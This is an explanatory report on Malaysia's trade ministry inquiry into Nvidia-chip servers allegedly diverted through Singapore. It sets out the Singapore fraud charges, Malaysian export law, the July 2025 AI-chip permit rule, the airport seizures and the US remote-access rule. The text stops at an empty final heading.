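# Malaysia's trade ministry investigation into Nvidia servers linked to the Singapore fraud case

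## What is the Singapore fraud case, and how did it lead to Malaysia?

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over purchases of computer servers from the American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to the manufacturers about who would use the machines. According to Singapore's home affairs minister, the servers went to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. Singapore asked Malaysia for help tracing them from there. In March 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said it was investigating. By December 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies. No court has convicted any of them, and no official has said publicly where the servers ended up.

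An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the chips and relies on firms such as Dell and Supermicro to build the servers. Those firms sell the servers to data centre operators, directly or through intermediaries (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). In 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of high-performance AI chips to China to prevent it from obtaining the computing power used for advanced and military AI. Sellers now need a licence to send certain chips to China and some other destinations.

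Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends on where the chips end up, which a supplier cannot tell from the address on an invoice. So the supplier asks the buyer to name the end user, the company that will actually use the goods. Sending the goods to another user or country is called diversion, and an obvious way to hide it from the supplier is to name a false end user. Diversion was already a concern before the Singapore arrests. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report in The Information that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

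Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs restates in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Breaching the American rules is not in itself a crime there, but lying to obtain the goods can be fraud by false representation. This offence, under section 424B of the Penal Code, covers dishonestly making a false statement and carries up to 20 years in prison.

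### The alleged route

K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, described the servers' route at a press conference on 3 March 2025, five days after the police raids. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), he said American suppliers ("I think, Dell and Supermicro") had sold the servers to companies based in Singapore. He was certain that the servers then went to Malaysia, but not whether Malaysia was their final destination. He saw some basis for assuming that they had moved on, but would not speculate.

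He was just as careful about the servers' contents, telling reporters he could say only that investigators had assessed that they "may contain Nvidia chips". He did not know how many servers there were. The Star's *Up to S$1mil bail offered to three men charged with fraud in* (2025) is less cautious, reporting that he said the servers "most likely" contained items under US export control, where the transcript has "may".

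The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. Shanmugam said that the tip-off had not come from any country and that the United States had made no request in the matter. He also called the case "unrelated" to the speculation about evasion of US export controls. This makes more sense as a statement about who started the case and under which law than as one about the servers, since he had just allowed that they might contain controlled items, and he offered to support any American investigation.

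Singapore had asked the United States for documents because the suppliers had links there. It had also asked Malaysia whether the servers had gone anywhere else, since only Malaysia would have those records. Shanmugam said Singapore needed both sets of information to investigate and potentially prosecute. He did not accuse any Malaysian company of wrongdoing.

Twenty months later, it was still not publicly known whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers never entered the Singapore market. Police had been investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The ministry's statement covered a wider investigation that also includes the cloud computing company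 Megaspeed. The ministry also complained that Supermicro had given limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Department of Justice and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

Shanmugam and the police have also given different accounts of who was deceived. When a reporter asked Shanmugam who had received the false statements, he pointed to customs-related documents and said that if declarations to Singapore's own agencies about the servers' ultimate destination were inaccurate, those agencies "would have been defrauded". The fraud charges police have since described name only the suppliers as deceived and concern the servers' end user. A prosecutor can in principle prove that a buyer was not the real end user without proving which country the machines reached, so a conviction in Singapore might leave Malaysia's question unanswered.

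### The charges

Police carried out the raids on 26 February 2025. A Reuters reporter at the press conference spoke of 22 locations and nine arrests. Shanmugam did not confirm either number and suggested that the reporter write in, though Malay Mail later also gave nine arrests. (The number 22 turns up again in a police statement of April 2026, but there it counts the individuals and companies under investigation.)

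The first three defendants were Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, Singaporeans who worked for the Aperia group of technology companies, and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of conspiring in 2024 to defraud Dell and Supermicro by promising that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. They accused Li of telling Supermicro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user, and of accessing a corporate bank account without authorisation. On 13 March the court offered the men bail of between S$600,000 and S$1 million, according to The Star.

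Prosecutors told the same hearing that the case against Wei and Woon involved about $250 million and Li's about $140 million. Most accounts repeat the combined figure of $390 million, which Malay Mail, citing Channel News Asia, gives in US dollars. However, The Star's article uses the same plain dollar sign for these sums and for a bail amount in Singapore dollars. If the larger sums were also in Singapore dollars, the total would be about US$293 million at the article's exchange rate. The 2026 police statements do not resolve which currency was meant. Both totals predate most of the current charges.

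The court adjourned the case from March to 2 May, and on 27 June prosecutors asked for another eight weeks. By then, police had examined 35 of 53 electronic devices and held ten interviews since the May hearing, but some of the local and foreign agencies they had asked for evidence had not replied. Malay Mail reported that Li's lawyer objected to the delay and then withdrew the objection. The court set the next date for 22 August.

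Jenny Lim, who was the chief financial officer of Aperia International, became the fourth defendant on 2 April 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud By False* (2026), she allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell falsely that Aperia International would be the end user.

In July 2026, prosecutors added charges against all four individuals and, for the first time, charged companies: three in the Aperia group, and Luxuriate Your Life. They also added Asus to the list of deceived suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) changes the account of what Li told Supermicro. In this version, he twice claimed in November 2023 to work for Luxuriate Your Life, and said that the firm would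 keep the machines and rent them out. Police say he actually controlled the firm.

The July charges also cover the alleged proceeds. Police allege that Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million, and that about S$3.2 million more reached his bank accounts. Lim and Woon each face a laundering charge over roughly S$1 million. Police barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, though headlines described the full S$56 million as seized.

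Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told Alkhatib (2026, *Nvidia chips case*) that their clients will contest every charge. They described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing.

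The fifth person is Shi Bingzhe, whom police charged on 13 November 2026 together with two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Press accounts of his charges differ. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) gives the charge as consenting to fraud by false representation in one sentence and as acquiring the benefits of crime in a photo caption. Tan's early report, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026), dates the charges to 12 November and specifies only one of the 41. The title of the police release, Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), may have added to the confusion, because it goes on to describe the whole case as fraud on suppliers.

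Shi is charged with money laundering, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the police release, and CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia* (2026). Police allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global, obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global, and he allegedly consented to what the companies did. In these charges, prosecutors do not accuse him of lying to a supplier. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global 35, apparently one for each transaction.

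The two sets of charges depend on each other. Aperia International can hardly have been the end user of the 917 servers if it passed them to other companies. It is also hard to see how the servers could count as the benefits of fraud if the fraud charges against Aperia failed.

As of early December 2026 the charges stand as follows, by the counts that police, Alkhatib and EconoTimes give.

| Defendant | Role at the time | Charges |
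|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 1 computer misuse, 1 under the Companies Act |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering |
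| Aperia International | Company | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Company | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Company | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company | 2 fraud |
| Superphi | Company | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Company | 35 money laundering |

None of the published accounts of the charges places the 917 servers in Malaysia. The buyers that police name are Singapore companies, and the allegation does not cover what happened to the servers after that sale. The police statements of April and July 2026 do not mention Malaysia either. Some or all of the servers may well be the machines that Shanmugam described, since the dates overlap with the alleged fraud and the seller is the company at the centre of it. But the account of the Malaysian leg of the route comes from the minister's remarks in March 2025 and his ministry's written statement in November 2026,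 and neither gave a number of servers.

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026), the four earlier defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026. There have been no later reports of a plea, or of another hearing after Shi's first appearance. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

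### China and DeepSeek

Much of the interest in the case comes from its timing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant built at a fraction of the cost of its American rivals, and US technology stocks lost about US$1 trillion. The Trump administration began to look into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, which looked suspicious for such a small country. On 18 February Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the goods billed there never entered the country. The first fraud charges came nine days later.

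Press reports soon linked the two stories. Malay Mail, for example, described the February raids as part of an investigation into suspected attempts to ship Nvidia chips from Singapore to China. Singapore's officials have not confirmed that the servers were bound for China or that the case is linked to DeepSeek. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Shanmugam about both, he said that the servers had gone to Malaysia, that this was what was known at the time, and that he would share any further information at an appropriate time. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore. The police statements of April and July 2026 and the ministry's statement of November do not mention China or DeepSeek.

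Bloomberg reported a more specific claim about China in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg said that Aperia Cloud Services had bought Dell servers with Nvidia's H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked those servers to an AI company in Shanghai. It relied on the filings and one person familiar with the purchase, and did not say how the equipment was acquired. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so even if the report is right, it concerns a different company.

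## What did the Malaysian trade ministry say in 2025?

In 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) looked into two separate matters involving Nvidia servers. In March it began investigating whether servers from the Singapore fraud case had come to Malaysia. In June it began checking a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had brought data to Malaysia to train an AI model on rented Nvidia servers. In both matters, MITI said it was trying to establish whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, and it announced no breach in either. In July its minister said there was no evidence of chip smuggling so far. No later result is known from before November 2026.

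Trade minister Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz had been answering questions about chips since before the arrests in Singapore. On 7 February 2025 he denied claims that AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to Nurunnasihah Ahmad Rashid's *Malaysia Committed To Export Controls, Denies AI Chip Smuggling Claims To China*. He said Malaysia did not want anyone to exploit its position as a semiconductor and logistics hub. He also said it firmly followed the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls the export and transit of sensitive goods, and he counted semiconductors among those goods. In March his ministry explained that the Act did not cover the AI chips at issue.

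### The servers from Singapore

MITI first responded on the evening of 3 March, after Shanmugam's press conference. It told Malaysian reporters that it was investigating the alleged movement of the chips from Singapore and would comment "once we get further details" (Bernama, *MITI Investigating Allegation Nvidia's AI Chips Moved To Malaysia From Singapore*, 2025). The ministry had not yet raised the question of Malaysian law.

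Tengku Zafrul went further in an interview with CNBC on 4 March. According to The Star's *Malaysia data centre market shaken by Singapore’s chip smuggling probe* (2025), he said that the police and customs were investigating, and that authorities were asking data centre firms whether the servers had gone to the right parties. He warned that companies would "be held accountable" if they were not using the chips themselves. The warning was about diversion, but it is unclear what offence he had in mind, since passing on a server is not in itself a crime.

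Late that evening, MITI issued a press statement saying, according to The Star, that officials were acting "to establish whether Malaysian laws had been breached" when the chips were allegedly sent from Singapore. This was its first statement on the Singapore servers to raise a possible breach of Malaysian law. MITI also promised to work with the United States and Singapore on the trade in these chips, but it had not committed to publishing its conclusion about a breach or saying where the servers were.

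On 6 March a senator asked Tengku Zafrul what the government was doing to stop Malaysia from becoming an intermediary for restricted chips bound for China. Tengku Zafrul told the Dewan Negara, the upper house of parliament, that an investigation had begun with the police, customs, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission and "parties from the United States". He said there were "no findings or reports" at that point indicating that the matter "actually exists", according to Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*.

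He was describing what the investigation had found after only three days, so his statement may not be the denial it sounds like. It is still odd, because Singapore's home affairs minister was certain the servers had gone to Malaysia. Perhaps Singapore was relying on its own export records, which Malaysian customs had not yet matched to an import.

Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) describes his position in March differently. It reports him saying that local investigations had found no evidence that the servers had arrived at the Malaysian data centre to which they had purportedly been sold. The difference matters because Malaysia has nothing to explain if the servers never entered the country, but if they entered and never reached the data centre, that is what one would expect if someone had diverted them. The remark also implies that investigators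 had a particular data centre in mind, which the article does not name.

MITI gave its fullest account of the legal position on 17 March, in written replies to The Star's business desk. It said that the Strategic Trade Act "was not violated for this transaction", because AI chips were not on the list of strategic items that need a permit. Various authorities were still assessing whether anyone had broken other laws. The headline of The Star's report, *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025), covers only the first point and could be mistaken for the outcome of the investigation. MITI could reach that conclusion from the list alone, so it is not evidence of where the servers had gone.

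(In the same replies MITI referred to "the Nvidia chips being diverted via Malaysia", eleven days after its minister had told senators that there was no finding that this had happened. It was probably repeating the terms of the question. I would not read it as an admission.)

MITI also explained why it had not added the chips to the list. It said the European Union and most countries with similar laws did not control them, and neither did Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand or Laos. The Act exists to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so the ministry would have to work out which technology could contribute to such weapons. Listing the chips would also require a permit for every shipment to every country, including the United States, which would affect American manufacturers based in Malaysia.

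This reflected Malaysia's general policy of not recognising unilateral sanctions or export restrictions unless the United Nations has adopted them. MITI nevertheless acknowledged that Washington might respond with heavier restrictions on Malaysia's semiconductor companies. It said it would continue a joint programme with the United States to make companies aware of the American rules on AI chip exports to China, although the ministry did not itself enforce those rules.

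On 25 March Tengku Zafrul told reporters that the case was still under investigation. The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe* (2025) quotes him as saying that the team consisted of MITI, the police, customs and the communications regulator. He had named the same Malaysian agencies on 6 March, along with the American parties, whom he did not mention this time. He described MITI both as part of the team and as cooperating with it, which leaves some doubt about who was in charge day to day. He also said that the media would hear of any updates, the closest he came in March to promising to publish the team's findings.

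### Washington's request and the data centre task force

A couple of days before those remarks, the Financial Times published an interview in which Tengku Zafrul described what the United States wanted. According to Reuters' *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*, Washington suspected that many high-end Nvidia chips entering Malaysia were ending up in China, and it had asked Malaysia to "monitor every shipment" involving Nvidia chips. He said the aim was for servers to reach their intended data centres and "not suddenly move to another ship".

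This was a much larger job than tracing one group of servers. Malaysia would have to know when each shipment arrived, confirm that it had reached the right building, and presumably check later that it was still there. Exporters did not then need a strategic trade permit for these chips, so MITI could not rely on permit applications to learn when they were leaving. Tengku Zafrul told the newspaper, "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not," according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. He added that the United States was also pressuring companies throughout the supply chain.

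He also told the Financial Times that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation of data centres. The task force predated the Singapore case, although he mentioned it in an interview about Nvidia chips. MITI had announced it on 25 February, the day before the police raids in Singapore. It was originally set up to address the industry's rapid growth, including investment projections, energy consumption, infrastructure readiness and problems with regulation.

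The two ministers chaired the task force jointly and held its first meeting on the afternoon of 6 March, a few hours after Tengku Zafrul's answer in the Dewan Negara. He mentioned the meeting in that answer while promising to keep watching for fraud by companies that import servers, so chips had evidently been added to the agenda by then. But none of the accounts describes the task force as investigating the Singapore servers. The team of agencies he named on 25 March did that.

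Malaysia had much to lose from heavy-handed controls. Benzinga reports more than $25 billion of investment in data centres in the southern state of Johor over 18 months, from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. US officials were still raising export controls in May, when Tengku Zafrul spoke at an event hosted by the think tank Chatham House. Export Compliance Daily's *US Urging Malaysia to Secure Sensitive Tech Exports Malaysian Official Says* (2025) reports that he said American officials had focused mainly on "economic security", including export controls, and that Malaysia was trying to make sure it had safeguards for semiconductors.

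### The Wall Street Journal report

The second matter began with a Wall Street Journal article published on 13 June. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The plan was to train the model there and take it home.

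The newspaper reported where the servers in this case were, so the question is who was using them, whereas in the Singapore case it is still unclear where the servers went. The engineers carried their data into Malaysia by hand, and the finished model was to leave the country while the chips stayed. This closely resembles remote access, in which a customer uses chips in another country over a network. Either way, a Chinese company gets the computing power without importing the chips.

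This also means the monitoring Washington asked for in March would not have caught it. An inspector checking that the 300 servers had reached the right data centre, and had not been moved to another ship, could have found them all in place. The inspector would have needed the rental contracts or the operator's customer records to learn who was using them.

On 18 June, MITI said it was "still in the process of verifying" with other agencies whether "any domestic law or regulation has been breached", according to Arab News' *Malaysia trade ministry probing reports of Chinese firm’s use of Nvidia AI* (2025). Like the 4 March statement about the shipment from Singapore, this one raises a possible breach of Malaysian law, but it belongs to a separate inquiry into the Chinese company's use of servers in Malaysia.

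The mix-up is understandable because the engineers reportedly arrived at about the time of Shanmugam's press conference, and the AFP article in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), covers both the June statement and the Singapore charges.

Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* gives the fullest account of the rest of the June statement, which gave the Chinese company little reason to worry. MITI repeated that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act. It said that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. It also offered to help any government monitor trade in goods under that government's own export controls. MITI was committed to checking the report but did not say which law the company might have broken.

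AFP also reports MITI as saying that it was illegal for any person or firm to circumvent export controls. Bernama's version is weaker, saying that Malaysia "stands firm against" anyone who attempts it. I think Bernama's is the safer reading, because MITI went on to say that Malaysia was neutral on unilateral sanctions. It had only "advised" companies to follow other countries' export controls where these applied to their international business. It gave the risk of secondary sanctions as its reason. These are penalties one country imposes on foreign companies for dealing with its targets. Companies would have little need for that advice if Malaysian law already required them to follow the American rules.

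China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Beijing required Chinese companies to obey local laws and that it opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China".

### Results before November 2026

On 15 July 2025, the day after MITI introduced a permit rule for US-origin AI chips, Tengku Zafrul said of chip smuggling, "So far, we have not found any (evidence)," according to Bernama's *MITI Finds No Evidence Of AI Chips Smuggling* (2025). He added that the ministry had asked the United States and "big players" to cooperate, and that "the investigation continues". In his view, demand from Malaysia's growing data centre industry had raised "some red flags" abroad.

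The scope of his answer is unclear. Free Malaysia Today reported that he ruled out only evidence of "large-scale" smuggling, but Bernama did not report that qualification. In both accounts he spoke about smuggling in general and did not say whether investigators had found the servers from Singapore or established that the servers never arrived in Malaysia. His answer also does not settle the June matter, because renting a server to a Chinese company is not smuggling.

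Neither MITI nor the Malaysian parliament is known to have published a result of either inquiry between that press conference and the end of October 2026. The press may have overlooked a written parliamentary answer, but it would be surprising if MITI had reached a conclusion about the servers without anyone reporting it, given the attention the case was getting.

In November 2026, AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reported that MITI was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had since left the country. Two days later, The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reported that the home minister had disclosed a separate police investigation, opened in April 2025, the month after Tengku Zafrul named the police as members of the team.

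## What would have to be shown for Malaysian law to have been broken?

Malaysian law was broken only if someone sent the servers in the Singapore case out of Malaysia without a permit required at the time, or lied about them to Malaysian customs. Proof that the servers reached China in breach of US export controls would not be enough. MITI restated in November 2026 that Malaysia does not enforce controls that other countries impose unilaterally, AsiaOne reported.

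Malaysia had no permit rule aimed at AI chips until 14 July 2025, and the false statements alleged in Singapore date from November 2023 to February 2025. If the servers left Malaysia in that period with accurate paperwork, it is quite possible that nobody broke Malaysian law.

### The Strategic Trade Act

The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Strategic Trade Act, makes it an offence to export, tranship or bring in transit "strategic items" without a permit. These are goods and technology that the trade minister has officially listed. Taking goods out of Malaysia counts as exporting them wherever they came from, so the bill has no separate category for re-export.

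MITI said in March 2025 that AI chips were not on the strategic list, so the Singapore servers probably did not need a permit. However, the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, advised exporters to check whether their chips already met the list's technical specifications, in which case they needed a permit regardless of the July 2025 rule. A server could also be on the list even if its chips were not. Several categories in the July 2025 rule cover computers and encryption equipment that are already on the list and exceed a certain processing power. A server in one of those categories would have needed a permit all along.

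The 2023 version of the list applies here, which was in force until June 2025. The Strategic Trade Controller, the MITI official who runs the permit system, decides disputes about what the list covers. MITI's March statement suggests that the Controller would rule that the servers were not on it, but the ministry has not published the server models or how it classified them.

Under Section 12 of the Act, anyone who knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. The authorities then decide whether the export can go ahead and whether it needs a permit. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with people engaged in such work. Training a commercial chatbot would not normally be a restricted activity.

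The minister can also name foreign buyers as prohibited or restricted end users. Nobody may send goods from Malaysia to a prohibited end user, even unlisted goods, and sending them to a restricted end user requires a special permit. These provisions and section 12 were in force throughout the period of the alleged fraud. They could apply to a server that left in 2024 if its buyer was on Malaysia's own list or the exporter had reason to suspect a link to weapons. No official has alleged that either condition was met.

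An individual who knowingly fails to notify under section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both, according to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*. For a company the maximum fine is RM20 million. These maximums are halved where the offender acted without intent or knowledge. (The 2010 bill set the same figures as minimums.)

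### The July 2025 rule on AI chips

The permit rule applies section 12. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) took effect on 14 July, the day the Controller signed it, and defines "Advanced AI Chips" by performance. The main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 150 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Some less powerful data centre chips also qualify if their performance is high enough for their area. The directive covers computers that contain qualifying chips, so it can apply to whole servers.

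Under the guideline, a company checks its product against these specifications and emails an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment. On the form, the company states who the end user is, whether that user is a military body, and the goods' final destination. The secretariat then tells the company whether it needs a permit. Goods in Malaysia's free trade zones are not exempt.

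The permit application must include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. A company may therefore be unable to get a Malaysian permit without an American licence, which gives US export controls a role in Malaysian procedure that they did not have before. The rule does not cover imports. MITI said in November 2026 that bringing AI chips into Malaysia required no permit or licence.

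It is less clear which exports the rule covers. MITI's press statement announcing it, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), said that "all" exports, transhipments and transits of these chips now needed a permit. But the directive itself requires notice only from someone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips are for a restricted activity, meaning one linked to weapons of mass destruction. The directive also applies to chips from any country, whereas the press statement mentions only those of US origin.

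Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie thought it unclear how closely MITI would police ordinary commercial exports, including sales to Chinese technology companies. MITI has kept to a broader reading. In its guideline, it asks for the form whenever a product meets or might meet the specifications, and in November 2026 it again described the permit as compulsory for high-performance US chips.

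MITI could try to defend that reading from the wording of section 12, which also imposes the duty on a person whom the authorities have "informed" that an item may be used for a restricted activity. The directive tells all exporters that advanced AI chips may be used in this way, and MITI could argue that this general notice is enough to inform them under the section. But the directive then limits the duty to people who know or suspect such a use. No court is known to have ruled on the point. Until one does, a company that openly shipped chips to a Chinese internet firm without a permit would have a serious defence.

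MITI could have acted sooner. Its *Announcements* (2025) include a section 12 directive on ball bearings from December 2024, when the alleged fraud in Singapore was still going on. Adding AI chips to the strategic list would be a more complete solution, because exporters of listed goods need a permit whether or not they suspect a weapons use. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering adding US chips and that the new rule would close "regulatory gaps" in the meantime. In April 2026, MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still dated the list's latest amendment to June 2025.

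### False declarations to customs

A conviction would be simpler to obtain under the Customs Act 1967. MITI said in its November 2026 statement that giving customs false information about AI chips is a serious offence under that Act. This offence does not depend on the strategic list or the July 2025 rule, so it could cover a server that left Malaysia in 2024.

Investigators would need the declaration made to Malaysian customs and evidence that it was false, for instance about the contents or the destination. The lies alleged in Singapore would not be enough, since the accused allegedly told them to the suppliers. Johari Abdul Ghani, by then trade minister, made a similar point on 18 November 2026 when he said Malaysia had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data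 centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted to know who had re-exported the chips and to see the manifests, the cargo lists submitted for each shipment.

### A server re-exported in mid-2024

Proof that the servers went to China would not be enough for MITI to prosecute anyone. Suppose a company sent one there from Malaysia in mid-2024 and described it accurately to customs. The company made no false declaration, and if MITI is right that the server was not on the strategic list, it needed no permit. It therefore did nothing illegal in Malaysia unless there was a link to weapons or the buyer was on Malaysia's own list. It may still have broken American law, and whoever bought the server may have committed fraud in Singapore.

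The answer would change if the goods were falsely described, because the Customs Act would then apply, or if they left Malaysia after the July 2025 rule took effect. That rule applies to the export regardless of when the company bought the server, so it covered servers obtained in 2024 that were still in Malaysia on 14 July 2025. Anyone holding such servers when Singapore police carried out raids in February 2025 had four and a half months to move them before the rule took effect.

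### The same server re-exported in October 2026

If the company waited until October 2026 and shipped the server without notifying MITI or obtaining a permit, then under the ministry's reading of the rule it committed an offence. It could still argue that it had no reason to suspect a weapons use. If it had also misdescribed the server, prosecutors could avoid that argument by charging it under the Customs Act.

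Customs says both things happened in two shipments it seized at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. On 5 June, officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million. The servers had arrived by air and were bound for another Asian country. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), the shipper had declared them as "computer components". The airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, said sending them on would have required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act.

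On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same free trade zone. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as RM49.5 million, or RM1.65 million each, more than twice the average for the June servers. This time the servers were declared as "electronic components". They had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without the required permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

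Aspalila Ag Tuah, the customs director by October, said officials suspected the same syndicate in both cases. They had linked it to at least five cases, involving chips worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably much smaller, unless her total was very rough.

Customs withheld the countries of origin and destination in both cases, citing continuing investigations. It also did not publicly identify the chips' manufacturer or the servers' owner. After each seizure, it called in a Malaysian company, which had facilitated the shipment, to assist the investigation. MITI had warned in September 2025 that the new rule created a "legal liability" for freight forwarders, but customs has not said whether these companies were forwarders. No charges over either seizure had been reported by early December 2026. No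 official or news report has linked the seized servers to the Singapore case.

Customs is enforcing the permit rule, at least against goods that were also misdescribed, but the seizures do not yet show that a court would uphold the rule against an exporter who described the goods truthfully.

### A server that stays in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian data centre keeps the server and rents it to a Chinese company, much like the arrangement reported in June 2025. Nobody exports the server, so the permit rule does not apply. Importing it required no permit, and the customs declaration can be accurate.

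Sending a finished AI model abroad electronically may count as an export under the Strategic Trade Act, which covers electronic transfers of technology, including some software and data. But sending an unlisted model to China would be an offence only in the same narrow circumstances as sending an unlisted server, such as a suspected link to weapons.

On 12 November 2026, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). This suggests that existing law does not already give the government that power.

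The United States acted first. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June that US rules already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to cover remote access as well. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

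BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that remotely provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies to transfers within a country as well as exports, so selling a server to another data centre in the same country could need a US licence. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

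The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

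None of this makes renting the server to a Chinese company an offence in Malaysia. The supplier or the data centre might be liable under US law, but MITI would still need a Malaysian law to enforce. The new rule also came too late to apply to what happened to the Singapore servers in 2024.

### Malaysia's response to the US rule

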